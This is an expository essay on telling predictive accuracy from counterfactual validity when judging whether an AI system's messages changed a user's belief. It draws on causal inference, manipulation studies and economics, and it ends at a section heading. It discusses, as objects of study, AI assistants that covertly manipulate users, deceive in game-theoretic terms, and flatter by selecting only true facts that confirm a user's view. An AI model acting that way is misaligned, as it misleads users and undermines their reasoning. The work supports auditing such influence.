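# Predictive accuracy and counterfactual validity in learned models of human belief

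## What has to be known to say that a message changed a belief

A learned model of human belief is a statistical model, usually a neural network, that researchers fit to records of what people said or chose and use to predict what people will say or choose. Its predictive accuracy is easily confused with its counterfactual validity. Predictive accuracy is how closely the model's outputs match recorded responses, under the conditions in which those responses arose. Counterfactual validity is how correct the model is about the beliefs people would have held after a different message or none, which nobody could record. It matters whenever someone says that an AI system manipulated a person, because part of that accusation is that the person would otherwise have believed something else.

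To say that a message changed a person's belief, we have to know what she would have believed at the same moment if the message had been different or had never come. This is her counterfactual belief, and ratings taken before and after the message don't measure it. For example, a user who sleeps badly asks an AI assistant about a supplement. She rates the claim "it works" at 40 out of 100 before she asks and at 70 after she reads the answer. The second rating alone doesn't show a change, because someone who had been at 70 all along would give the same number. The two ratings together show a rise of 30 points, but the answer may not have caused it. She may have kept thinking while she typed, remembered a colleague who is convinced the supplement works, or considered her rating more carefully the second time.

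The case closely resembles a study from the AI company Google DeepMind, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). Participants read about two fictitious supplements and marked their preference between them from 0 to 100. When the supplements were for sleep, one worked fast but risked morning grogginess, while the other worked slowly with less risk. Participants then either talked to a language model or turned over a set of information cards, and marked their preference again. The study included the card group to provide a comparison that before-and-after ratings alone could not.

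### Potential outcomes

Statisticians represent the missing number using potential outcomes notation. Y(1) is the belief the user would hold given the message, and Y(0) is the belief she would hold under the baseline condition the message is compared with. Both values are for the same person at the same time, and the message's effect on her is Y(1) − Y(0). She read the answer, so Y(1) is 70 and Y(0) is unknown. Nobody can observe both values for the same unit, whether a person or a piece of laboratory equipment. In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) named this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

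One way around the problem is to assume that an earlier measurement can stand in for the missing one. For example, people conclude that flicking a switch caused the light because the room was dark a second earlier and would have stayed dark. According to Holland, this inference requires that the response without the cause not depend on when it is measured (temporal stability) and that the earlier measurement not alter the later response (causal transience). Treating the user's 40 as her Y(0) requires both assumptions, which are much more plausible for a light than for a person who has just had to say whether a supplement works.

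Greenland (2005), in *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation*, puts a size on the mistake. His example is mortality in Kosovo before and after Yugoslavia revoked its autonomy. A before-and-after difference compares a subject at two times, whereas an effect compares one subject under two actions. For the user, the gap between the two quantities is

(70 − 40) − (70 − Y(0)) = Y(0) − 40.

The before-and-after figure overstates the effect by 10 points if she would have reached 50 without the message, and understates it by 10 if she would have fallen to 30. Correcting the figure requires Y(0), her rating without the message, which more careful rating cannot provide.

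Holland's other way around the problem is to estimate the average effect over a population instead of the effect on one person. The average treatment effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0), which equals the mean of Y(1) minus the mean of Y(0), so researchers can estimate it by using different people for each mean. If an answer raises belief by 20 points in half its readers and lowers it by 20 in the other half, the average effect is zero, which describes none of them. Holland warns that when effects vary this much, the average may be irrelevant to a particular person, however carefully researchers estimate it.

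### Three kinds of data

Whether one group can stand in for another depends on how the data arose.

Observational data are records in which nobody assigned at random who received which message, such as chat logs joined to a later survey. Suppose that people who asked the assistant rate the supplement at 60 on average, and people who did not ask rate it at 45. Where the effect is the same for everyone, Holland shows that the gap between the groups equals

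effect + [mean Y(0) of those who asked − mean Y(0) of those who did not].

If the people who asked were already enthusiastic and would have averaged 55 without the answer, the answer added 5 points and the other 10 are the difference in brackets. That difference is due to confounding, in which a shared cause, here prior enthusiasm, leads people both to receive the message and to hold the belief. Its size can't be determined from the logs alone, even with a model that fits them perfectly.

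Passive-task data come from surveys and fixed laboratory tasks in which nobody is trying to change the participant's mind. They are good for learning people's initial beliefs. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, a study of AI advice, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of statement alone explained 23% of the variance in participants' ratings before any conversation. A model can therefore gain some predictive accuracy just by learning which claims people find more plausible. Ratings like these do not compare beliefs with and without a message.

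Randomised data come from experiments in which chance decides who receives the message. Chance is unrelated to enthusiasm for supplements, so the term in brackets is zero apart from sampling error, and the difference between the group means estimates the average treatment effect. These experiments require researchers to write messages and recruit people, and the estimate holds for those messages and that population. Applying it to other messages or other people is called transport and requires further assumptions.

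### Two kinds of model that could supply the missing belief

Regulators, outside auditors and developers' own safety staff who have to verify a limit on manipulation must assess a great many conversations, each containing new text written for one person and none with a control group. Yet such limits can depend on causation. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, as Akbulut and colleagues describe it, prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A model that returned a correct Y(0) for each conversation would let verifiers check the causal part of such a limit without running a trial for every message.

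A learned predictor of belief takes in a text, and perhaps some facts about a person, and outputs that person's likely belief, judgement or choice. Its accuracy comes from human data, and it needs no explicit theory of how minds change. Shen and colleagues tested language models as predictors in a study where 1,035 people in the United States and Britain discussed an everyday question with an assistant, which in some conditions had a hidden incentive, and rated a related statement before and after. The models' predictions of the shift correlated with the real shifts at roughly 0.3 to 0.5. Such a predictor would be useful to a verifier because it accepts any message in ordinary words, including one that nobody has trialled. If it is given a neutral answer about the supplement in place of the real one, it will output a number, but that number may not be the user's Y(0). The models in this study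 had to predict the rating after the conversation minus the rating before it, so even perfect predictions would not show how much of the shift the assistant caused.

In a Bayesian observer model, the modeller explicitly specifies a prior, which is the probability the person gives a claim before seeing the evidence, and a likelihood, which is how probable each piece of evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Bayes' rule then determines the new belief. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents such a model of a chatbot user. In each round the simulated user voices an opinion, the bot privately draws two facts and reports one, and the user updates. A favourable fact has probability 3/5 if the hypothesis is true and 2/5 if it is false, so each favourable report multiplies the user's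 odds on the hypothesis by 1.5 if the user believes the bot is impartial.

The same numbers fit the supplement case. A user who starts at 40 holds odds of 2 to 3. Three favourable reports multiply the odds by about 3.4 and bring her to 69, close to the 70 she gave. Had the assistant reported two favourable facts and one unfavourable, she would have ended at 50. The model therefore gives a counterfactual belief and an effect of 19 points without further data. Readers can inspect every assumption, and changing the message only requires changing an input. But the 50 is right only if the modeller gave her the right prior and likelihoods, and a user who distrusted the assistant would need different ones. Chandra and colleagues chose plausible values rather than fitting them to people, because they wanted to know how an ideal reasoner would fare.

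A single system can also combine the two approaches. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) represents a simulated person's beliefs as a Bayesian network, a graph of related claims with probabilities attached. A language model splits each incoming message into separate arguments and scores how each bears on those claims. The learned model therefore interprets the text, while an explicit rule updates the beliefs.

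### Definitions that refer to what would have happened

A verifier also has to know what counts as a breach, and research on deceptive AI is often vague about this. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) cites an earlier review of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games, 39% of which gave no formal definition of deception. The more exact definitions refer to what would have happened otherwise.

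Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues define deception within structural causal games, which Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* as causal diagrams that contain chance events, several agents' decisions and their payoffs. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates the definition. Agent S deceives agent T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision, T believes the proposition, the proposition is false, and S does not believe it. T counts as believing the proposition if T acts as though T had observed it to be true, and would have acted differently on observing it to be false. By this test, the supplement user believes "it works" if she buys a bottle and would not have bought one on learning that it fails, regardless of the number she chooses on a slider.

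The worked example is a war game. A signaller, who is strong with probability 0.9, either defends or retreats. The target sees the move but not the signaller's strength, and wants to attack only a weak opponent. The signaller earns 2 for escaping attack and 1 for making the move its type prefers. A weak signaller prefers to retreat.

- If a weak signaller defends, the target holds off and the signaller earns 2.
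- If it retreats, which is the honest policy, the target attacks and the signaller earns 1.
- If the target were certain not to attack, the weak signaller would do better to retreat, and would earn 3.

The last line is the test of intention. The signaller defends in order to prevent the attack, since it would behave honestly if the attack were ruled out. The definition also depends on what the target would have done if it had seen the true strength. In a game, we can calculate both counterfactuals because the modeller wrote down the payoffs, but somebody has to estimate them for a person reading about a supplement.

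Hammond and colleagues describe three steps for computing a counterfactual from a full causal model. The first is to condition on what happened, since the user's 70 is evidence about how trusting or well informed she is. The second is to replace the real answer with the baseline, and the third is to run the altered model forward for the same user. They place counterfactual questions at the top of a hierarchy taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The bottom level, association, covers what readers of such answers tend to believe. The middle level, intervention, covers what readers would believe if the assistant gave all of them this answer. The top level covers what one user who in fact said 70 would have believed had she received the baseline instead. Each level requires stricter assumptions than the one below it.

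The same unknown appears in a proposal for training AI systems. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a part of the environment "delicate" when it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The proposal removes the agent's incentive to control such beliefs instead of trying to reward the right ones. It scores each action as if the delicate state had developed the way it would have under some default action. The designer replaces the state's real values with values from what Farquhar and colleagues call the "natural distribution".

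Suppose the assistant earns a reward when the user buys the supplement. Ordinary training then favours answers that raise her belief to 70. Under the proposal, the score counts only the purchase she would have made at her natural level of belief, so raising her belief earns nothing. The designer has to supply that natural level, which is Y(0) again. Farquhar and colleagues concede that experiments alone cannot identify these quantities beyond a single time step. A quantity is identified when the data and the stated assumptions allow only one answer. Further assumptions can make these quantities identifiable, and such assumptions are easiest to defend in a simulated environment. The system can still influence users after the incentive to do so is removed. In a simulated content recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, their method slowed the drift in users' preferences,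 but even random recommendations caused some drift.

### Four baselines for one answer

All of these definitions leave open what the message should be compared with. In Greenland's example, smoking a pack a day can cause lung cancer relative to not smoking, and prevent it relative to smoking two packs a day. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) face the same problem in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* when they ask what would count as the absence of a recommender system. It could mean random recommendations, posts in reverse chronological order, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all. They cite a 2022 attempt by Carroll and others to approximate that absence using a learned model of users.

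Four baselines are worth comparing for the supplement. The 70 and the 40 come from the case, and the other beliefs in the table are invented to show how much the result depends on the choice of baseline.

| Baseline | Her belief under it | Effect of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Her earlier belief | 40 | +30 |
| Silence: she gets no answer and reads nothing | 45 | +25 |
| A neutral answer from the same assistant | 50 | +20 |
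| What she would have read instead, such as a seller's page | 80 | −10 |

A person's belief before the message is the easiest baseline to obtain, but the weakest. Farquhar and colleagues allow it as a rough substitute for what the person would have believed without the message, where one expects relatively little change. Carroll and colleagues object that people change without anyone manipulating them, and that many changes are good, as when a news recommender keeps a reader informed.

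Using silence as the baseline at least compares the user's belief with what it would have been at the same moment if the assistant had said nothing. Moore and colleagues approximated this with a control group whose members rated a claim, such as "Social media are making people stupid", but discussed with the model whether dogs are better than cats. This design holds constant the passing of time, the experience of chatting and the repeated rating. A drawback of using silence as a standard for manipulation is that any informative answer counts as influence, even a correct and complete one from a pharmacist. Silence also differs from refusal, since an assistant that declines to discuss a supplement may make the user suspicious of the supplement.

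Using a neutral answer as the baseline separates the effect of a message's slant from the effect of giving information at all. This is similar to the baseline Farquhar and colleagues consider most principled, which is how the person's state would have developed under a trusted default policy. But somebody has to decide what counts as neutral. If the evidence for the supplement is poor, an even list of points for and against makes it look better than it is. Carroll and colleagues similarly object that natural baselines involve design choices that hide value judgements, and that the shifts people would undergo without the system might themselves be polarising.

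The last baseline, whatever she would have read instead, measures the difference the assistant makes to her life. It suits the question of whether assistants leave the public better or worse informed. But it is hard to know for any one person, and it is lenient. An assistant that misleads her somewhat less than a seller's page would have a negative measured effect on how misled she is. The cards used by Akbulut and colleagues were roughly this type of baseline, because they favoured one option, as a seller's page does. In the health task, people who talked to a model with a covert goal but no instruction to use manipulative tactics were less likely than the card readers to end with a stronger version of their initial preference. On this measure, the model had less influence than a set of one-sided cards, but it may still have had some.

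The neutral answer seems the most useful of the four baselines for verifying a limit on what an assistant may do, because the developer controls it and can give it to randomly chosen users. "If she had not been manipulated" does not define a single baseline. Greenland illustrates the problem with a heavy smoker who dies of lung cancer at 54. He might have lived much longer if he had never smoked, but if chemotherapy had cured the cancer, he might soon have died of a smoking-related heart attack. "No lung cancer death" covers both histories. Similarly, an assistant can avoid manipulating the user by staying silent or by rewriting its answer, and the two would leave her with different beliefs.

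### When an effect on belief is manipulation

Even if the baseline is settled and the effect is 20 points, the assistant may have produced it by telling the user about a well-run trial that the neutral answer left out. Good evidence often changes minds more than trickery does, so no size of effect is enough to establish manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object to the stricter view that all intentional influence is manipulation, because it would condemn a system that chooses mathematics exercises to help pupils learn.

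Their survey identifies four further conditions. The first is incentive, or whether training rewarded the system for influencing people in this way. The second is intent, which requires the system to act on that incentive reliably, through something that can be understood as planning. The third is covertness, the degree to which the person is unaware of the attempt. They argue that influence a person knows about is persuasion if she assents to it and coercion if she does not. The fourth is harm, and one definition they cite is also counterfactual: an action harms someone if she would have been better off on balance without it. They treat covertness as a likely prerequisite and leave the other three in dispute, intent partly because there is no agreement on how to measure it.

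Other authors focus on how the influence works. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) contrasts persuasion, which can work through reasons a person consciously evaluates, with manipulation, which often works covertly or uses emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities to avoid scrutiny. Shen and colleagues also look for hidden influence and exploited vulnerabilities, along with tailoring to the individual, but they don't require every feature to be present. On these accounts, the supplement answer is suspect if it exploited the user's exhaustion or if the assistant had an undisclosed interest in the sale.

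Akbulut and colleagues distinguish between harm in the process and harm in the outcome. On their view, trying to bypass someone's reasoning is a harm even if the person's belief does not change, and a verifier can look for such attempts in the transcript without a counterfactual. They searched their public-policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear and false urgency. But the frequency of these cues did not consistently predict whether participants changed their minds, so counting cues cannot replace estimating the effect on belief.

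A message can mislead without containing a false statement, so checking the answer for false statements is not enough either. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane and tells the friend about recent crashes, all of them real. Chandra and colleagues simulated a bot that was limited to true facts but could select those that best supported the user's latest opinion. More users became almost certain of a falsehood with this bot than with an impartial one. The bot had no goal of persuading users, so its behavior would not count as manipulation if manipulation requires an intent to change the user's mind in a particular direction. It could well count under a definition that requires only covert and harmful influence.

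## What observational data can and cannot settle about the effect of a message

A developer or auditor who wants to know whether an assistant's answers change users' beliefs will usually start with chat logs and survey responses, because collecting them doesn't require an experiment. Even a network that fits these observational data perfectly may be wrong about Y(0), what a user would believe without the message. A bigger network or a longer log does not remove this obstacle, because it is mathematical.

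### Three levels of question

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) describes the three levels of Judea Pearl's hierarchy: association (seeing), written P(y | x); intervention (doing), written P(y | do(x)); and counterfactuals (imagining), written P(y_x | x′, y′). The "do" means that something outside the system sets x, so x doesn't depend on users' own reasons for reading an answer. In the last expression, x′ and y′ are what actually happened, and y_x is the outcome if x had happened instead.

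*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference between seeing and doing with two dice. An observer learns only their sum and difference. If the sum is 2, both dice show 1 and the difference is 0. But if someone reports the sum as 2 regardless of the roll, the chance of a zero difference stays at 1 in 6.

Association and effect can have opposite signs. In a simulated population from the same work, 74% of patients who took a drug survived, against 32% of those who did not, but giving the drug to everyone would have lowered survival from 40% to 25%. The drug helped patients with a natural resistance to the disease and harmed the others. Doctors mostly prescribed it to patients with hypertension, and in this population only resistant people had hypertension.

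### Two worlds with the same records

Suppose that a survey of 1,000 users records whether each one read the assistant's answer and whether each one believes in the supplement.

| | Believe | Do not believe |
|---|---|---|
| Read the answer | 340 | 160 |
| Did not read it | 160 | 340 |

In world one, the answer has no effect on anybody. Half of the 1,000 users are inclined to believe in supplements. Of these 500, 80% read the answer, and 80% believe whether or not they read it. Of the other 500, 20% read it and 20% believe, again regardless of reading. The readers are therefore 400 inclined users, of whom 320 believe, and 100 others, of whom 20 believe. That makes 340 believers among 500 readers, or 68%. The same calculation for the non-readers gives 160 out of 500, or 32%.

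In world two, the table is the same, but chance decides who reads the answer, and reading it raises the share who believe from 32% to 68%.

In both worlds, the best possible prediction is a 68% chance of belief for a reader and 32% for a non-reader. Guessing "believes" for every reader and "does not believe" for everyone else is right 68% of the time in both. Any other measure of predictive accuracy is also equal, because it depends only on the four proportions in the table. Surveying a million users would give more precise estimates of those proportions but would not show which world the users are in. Testing the predictor on held-out users would not help either, since they come from the same world as the rest.

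The two worlds differ in what would happen if the assistant gave everyone the answer. In world one, 50% would believe the claim whether everyone or nobody read the answer, so the effect is zero. In world two, 68% would believe it if everyone read the answer and 32% if nobody did, an effect of 36 points. An auditor who switches the fitted predictor's input from "read" to "did not read" will get a 36-point drop in both worlds, which is correct only in world two.

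### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that rivals of this kind typically exist. They work with structural causal models, each of which lists the observed variables and the background factors, gives a function that sets each observed variable from the others and the background, and assigns probabilities to the background factors. Anyone with the full model can calculate the answer to a question at any level, but the theorem concerns someone who has only the answers at a lower level. A higher level "collapses" into a lower one if every model that agrees with the true one on the lower level also agrees with it on the higher. If intervention collapsed into association, we could draw all causal conclusions from correlations.

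According to the theorem, the levels almost never collapse, which means that if we drew the true model at random from any smooth distribution over models, the probability of a collapse would be zero. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) shows that the exceptions are also negligible in a second, topological sense. One exception is a system in which a coin flip sets one variable and another variable copies it. In that system, observations and experiments together settle every counterfactual. But exceptions occur only in the step from experiments to counterfactuals. Intervention never collapses into association, so for every model there is another that generates the same observational data and has different effects. In the proof, when the observed variables are related, this alternative model has a hidden cause that affects all of them, and none of them affects another. World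 one is an alternative of this kind to world two.

This limit also applies to neural networks, even though they can approximate any function. In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) studied neural causal models, in which a separate network sets each variable. They proved that for any structural causal model, some neural causal model matches its observational, interventional and counterfactual distributions, but that matching the observational data almost never guarantees a match on interventions. Networks that fit the logs equally well can therefore disagree about a message's effect, and training on the logs gives no reason to prefer the correct one.

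*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures how much causal information is missing from observational data. In one of its constructions, a coin flip sets a root variable, and the variables in two further layers all take the root's value in every observation. Each variable in the first layer may or may not influence each variable in the second. With ten variables in each layer, there are 100 possible links and 2¹⁰⁰ possible systems, all of which produce the same observational data. No method that learns only from observations can beat a blind guess among them, however large the sample. Ten well-chosen interventions would reveal every link. The case is extreme, since real variables are rarely perfectly correlated, but it shows that the missing information can grow much faster than the number of variables.

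Observational data combined with assumptions about the system often do determine an effect, so Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as a general impossibility result. The theorem also does not imply that the rival models are plausible, or that they disagree about every causal question. A predictor fitted to logs may have the effect right, as it does in world two, but its fit cannot be the reason for believing that it does.

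### How far the records narrow the effect

Observational data rule out some effects. In *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (1990), the economist Charles Manski introduced bounds that require no assumption about why people received a treatment. He computed them by filling in the missing outcomes with their most extreme possible values.

If all 1,000 users had read the answer, the 500 actual readers would still believe at a rate of 68%. We don't know the rate *a* at which the other 500 would have believed, so the overall share is

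0.5 × 68% + 0.5 × *a*,

which lies between 34% and 84%. If nobody had read it, the non-readers would still believe at 32% and the readers at some unknown rate *b*, so the share is

0.5 × 32% + 0.5 × *b*,

which lies between 16% and 66%. The lowest possible effect is 34 − 66 = −32 points, and the highest is 84 − 16 = +68 points.

For a yes-or-no belief, these bounds are always exactly 100 points apart, as the tutorial *Introduction to Partial Identification* also notes. Without any data, the effect could lie anywhere from −100 to +100, so the records halve the range. But the range always includes zero, so records of exposure and belief alone can never establish that a message had any average effect, or in which direction.

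Mild assumptions narrow the bounds considerably. If the answer never makes anyone less likely to believe, the lower bound rises to zero. If the readers would have been at least as likely to believe as the non-readers, both with the answer and without it, then *a* is at most 68% and *b* at least 32%, so the upper bound falls to 36 points. Under both assumptions, the effect lies between 0 and 36 points, with worlds one and two at opposite ends. Both assumptions seem reasonable for a favourable answer about a supplement, although a clumsy sales pitch might make some people less likely to believe.

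### Assumptions that deal with confounding

Going further takes stronger assumptions, which *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) treats as part of what distinguishes causal inference from the analysis of associations. The most common approach is to measure the confounders. If the survey had asked users how they feel about supplements in general, an analyst could compare readers with non-readers among the inclined users, do the same for the others, and average the results, weighting each group by its size. In world one, 80% of inclined users and 20% of the others hold the belief, whether or not they read the answer. The adjusted share is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50% both with and without the answer, so the estimated effect is zero, which is correct.

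This works only if the analyst has measured every important shared cause well. Suppose the question about supplements puts 10% of people in the wrong group. The same adjustment in world one then gives an estimated effect of about 17 points, nearly half the original error, although the true effect is still zero. Adding inputs to a predictor is not a safe remedy, even when they improve its accuracy. For example, whether a user later looked up the supplement's price may predict her belief very well, but if the answer prompted her to look, adjusting for the lookup hides part of the answer's effect.

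The approach also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of user includes some people who read the message and some who did not. If an assistant writes each answer to fit the user's history, there may be nobody with a similar history who received a different answer. A model that predicts how such a user would respond to a different answer is then extrapolating.

Researchers can use an instrument instead of measuring confounders. An instrument is something that changes who receives the message, shares no cause with belief, and affects belief only through the message. Suppose a server fault hits half the users, in effect at random, and 30% of them read the answer, compared with 70% of the other users. In world one, 50% of both groups believe. In world two, about 43% of the affected group and 57% of the other group believe, a gap of 14.4 points before rounding. Dividing this by the 40-point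 gap in reading gives 36 points, the correct effect.

That figure applies only to the users whose reading depended on the fault, and it assumes that the fault led no one to read who would not have read otherwise. Without such assumptions, Manski's bounds for an instrument put the average effect over all users between about −5 and +55 points. *Instrumental Variables, Selection Models, and Tight Bounds on the Average Treatment Effect* compares these bounds with ones that require stronger assumptions about how people come to be treated. The instrument could also be invalid, for example if the fault mostly hit rural areas, where people already felt differently about supplements, or if it made users distrust what the assistant had told them before.

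A causal diagram is more general. It has an arrow for each direct influence and a special mark for each pair of variables with a hidden shared cause. Leaving out an arrow or mark assumes that there is no such influence or shared cause. Given a diagram, known algorithms can be used to check whether the data determine an effect, and Xia and colleagues built the diagram's assumptions into neural networks. *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation* (Xia, Pan and Bareinboim, 2022) extended the method to counterfactual questions and to combinations of observational and experimental data.

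If a diagram of world two has only one arrow, from reading to belief, the effect calculated from the table is 36 points. If the diagram also includes a hidden shared cause of reading and belief, the effect can't be determined from the table. Nor can we use the table to determine which diagram is right. Pearl gives a similar example in which the shared cause has been measured. The effect can then be calculated from the data, but no pattern in the data could be evidence against the diagram, so confidence in the answer depends entirely on the assumptions. Emadi finds that knowing the graph removes nearly all of the missing information when there are no hidden shared causes and every combination of values can occur. When there are hidden causes, even a known graph can leave a gap that grows with the number of variables.

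Random assignment of messages is the easiest assumption to defend, because the developer can make it true. If the developer randomly varies many features of an answer, such as its length, its confidence or which studies it cites, a model can learn the effects of these changes from the resulting data without confounding. Predicting the effect of an answer that nobody has tried is a separate problem.

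### When the messages or the policy change

The average effect of 36 points in world two is correct for one answer, one population and one period. It may not hold for others, even when there is no confounding. The economist Robert Lucas made the classic statement of this problem in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Large statistical models of the economy were forecasting well in the short term, and governments used them to compare policies. Lucas argued that success at forecasting was unrelated to success at comparing policies. Even if a model described the existing economy perfectly, he argued, that economy would change with the policy, because people's decisions depend on what they expect the government to do.

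One of his examples closely resembles a person judging a message. A supplier sees the price of his own product rise. This may mean that demand for it has grown, in which case he should produce more, or only that all prices have risen. He can't see which, so he weighs the two by experience. His best estimate of the general price level is

(1 − θ) × (his own price) + θ × (the general level he expected), where θ = τ² / (σ² + τ²).

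Here τ² is how much individual prices vary around the general price level, and σ² is how much the general level varies unexpectedly. Suppliers' average output rises above its normal level by θβ for each unit by which prices exceed expectations, where β is how strongly suppliers respond to a real change in relative prices.

A statistician who fits past data will find a stable slope of θβ, which is right for the old policy but can mislead about a new one because θ depends on policy. If σ² and τ² are equal under the old policy, θ is one half. If a new policy makes general prices more erratic and triples σ², θ falls to one quarter and the slope halves. If the government instead raises inflation steadily, suppliers come to expect it and output does not rise at all, so a statistician who concluded from the slope that inflation raises output would be wrong.

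A model that predicts users' beliefs can become inaccurate when a company changes how its assistant selects what to report. In the chatbot model of Chandra and colleagues, three favourable reports raised a user's belief that a supplement works from 40% to 69% if she thought the bot impartial, with each report multiplying her odds by 1.5. Suppose the company makes the bot report a favourable fact whenever at least one of the two it draws is favourable, and users learn this. The chance of drawing at least one favourable fact is 84% if the supplement works and 64% if it doesn't, so a favourable report now multiplies the odds by only 1.31, and three reports raise the user's belief to 60%. A predictor fitted under the old policy would still predict 69%, even if its training data came from a perfect randomised trial.

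If users did not notice the change, they would keep multiplying by 1.5, and the old predictor would stay accurate for a while. Covert influence may therefore be easier to predict at first than influence people know about. Lucas expected people to discover an unannounced policy only gradually and in ways a model could not forecast. He concluded that responses to a new policy become predictable only when the people affected understand it.

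Economists have disputed how often the problem arises. Marcellino and Salmon (2002), in *Robust Decision Theory and the Lucas Critique*, argue that people may follow rules of thumb designed to work under many policies, so their behaviour need not change when the policy does. For example, a user might always halve the weight of anything an assistant recommends. They also point out that the critique is theoretical and that its relevance to any real case is an empirical question. This seems right for AI messages too. Experiments can measure whether, and how quickly, users adjust to a change in an assistant's slant.

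### What robustness and passive training can supply

A predictor's accuracy under many different interventions would be much better evidence than its accuracy on logs. Richens and Everitt (2024) make this precise in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They consider an agent that makes a decision under uncertainty, such as assigning a label to a case, and measure its regret, the gap between its expected score and the best possible score. The agent faces the same task after interventions that change the environment, and is told what changed. They prove that an agent with low regret across a large enough set of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model of the environment. The model is exact at zero regret, and for small regret its error is at most proportional to the regret.

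The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's choices. It applies mixtures of interventions, finds where the agent's best decision switches, and calculates the probabilities and causal links from those switching points. The two worlds illustrate why this works. A correct predictor must output 50% in world one and 68% in world two when told that everyone has received the answer. A predictor that gets this right whichever world it is in has in effect learned which one that is.

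The theorem applies only to agents that can cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, though Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer changes would still require some causal knowledge. Their proof also covers only decisions that do not alter the environment, so it applies to predicting a user's belief but not to an assistant whose answers change that belief. The theorem does not show how to make a predictor robust, and if the training data do not determine the causal model, no training method can produce the required performance. An auditor can know that a predictor is robust only by testing it under interventions, so the theorem makes experiments more informative but does not replace them.

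Language models are trained on reports of experiments as well as on observational data. Pearl argued in 2018 that a system that only optimises some property of observed data stays at the level of association, whatever its objective. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, reply that text on the internet includes descriptions of interventions, their outcomes and explanations of them. Experimental results are still evidence about interventions when a model learns them from text. A model trained on thousands of reports of persuasion trials therefore has some information from the second level of Pearl's hierarchy, intervention, so the hierarchy theorem does not rule out that it has learned the effects of messages.

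"Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models" tested passive training on systems of five variables. An agent learned purely by imitating an expert that intervened on each variable and then used the results to maximise one of them. Variable D never influenced variable E in the training examples. In the test, D was the strongest influence on E, and the agent still discovered this through its own interventions and earned close to the best possible reward. A language model with 70 billion parameters learned a similar task from four worked examples and generalised to a kind of feature that had never been the correct one in them, but only when the examples included explanations or reasoning.

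The agent in these experiments could intervene during the test, and follow-up experiments confirmed that watching was not enough. A predictor cannot intervene when an auditor asks it about a finished conversation. It can apply the results of earlier experiments on similar messages, which is transport, but it cannot run a new experiment on the user. Lampinen and colleagues also say that confounding remains a problem for passive learners, and that the causal systems they tested were small. Their argument removes one general reason for thinking that a language model cannot learn the effect of a message. It does not show that any particular estimate is correct, and confounding can return when someone uses the model to simulate a person.

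### Whether a Bayesian observer model escapes

A modeller can always estimate a message's effect with a Bayesian observer model by removing the message and running the update again. Bareinboim and colleagues accept that anyone who knows a system's mechanisms can work out causal effects from them, as may be possible in Newtonian physics or parts of molecular biology. If psychologists knew how a user weighs evidence as well as physicists know mechanics, a Bayesian model of her would give the right Y(0). In practice, the modeller assumes the prior and likelihoods or fits them to data, which may be the same logs that cannot settle whether a neural network's estimates of effects are correct.

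Both worlds can be described by a Bayesian model. Suppose the probability that people say they believe equals their degree of belief. In world one, half the users have a prior of 80% and half have a prior of 20%, the first half read the answer more often, and reading it leaves everyone's odds unchanged. In world two, everyone has a prior of 32%, and reading the answer multiplies their odds by about 4.5, which brings them to 68%. Both models fit the table exactly. Xia and colleagues note that their results hold for other classes of functions besides neural networks, so using an explicit rule for updating does not avoid the problem.

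For a single user, the ambiguity is in the parameters. All three models below describe a user who read three favourable reports and ended at 69%.

| Prior | What she thinks of the assistant | Odds multiplied per report | Belief after three reports | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | It is impartial | 1.5 | 69% | +29 |
| 50% | It picks favourable facts | 1.31 | 69% | +19 |
| 69% | Its reports are worthless | 1 | 69% | 0 |

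A rating of 40 from before the conversation would favour the first row, but only if we assume that nothing else changed her rating in the meantime.

The Bayesian model still has an advantage over an unconstrained network, because its assumptions have testable consequences. It predicts that after six favourable reports instead of three, the users in the table would reach 88%, 84% and 69%. An experimenter who randomly varied the number of reports could distinguish the three, provided that people update roughly as the model assumes. An unconstrained network can fit conversations with three reports equally well whatever it predicts for six. The network has the advantage with ordinary text, however, because a Bayesian modeller must first decide how much evidence each sentence contains.

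An explicit model of what the user thinks of the assistant also helps with transport. If the company changes how the bot selects facts and tells its users, the modeller can work out the new multiplier in advance, as in the fall from 1.5 to 1.31. Lucas similarly recommended that economists model how people's decision rules depend on policy. But Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, reports an argument by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon that the strategy proposed by Lucas and his fellow economist Thomas Sargent is open to Lucas's own critique. A Bayesian model of a user has a similar weakness if it fixes her opinion of the assistant, since a change in the assistant's behaviour may alter that opinion.

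## Why a controlled trial still leaves one person's counterfactual open

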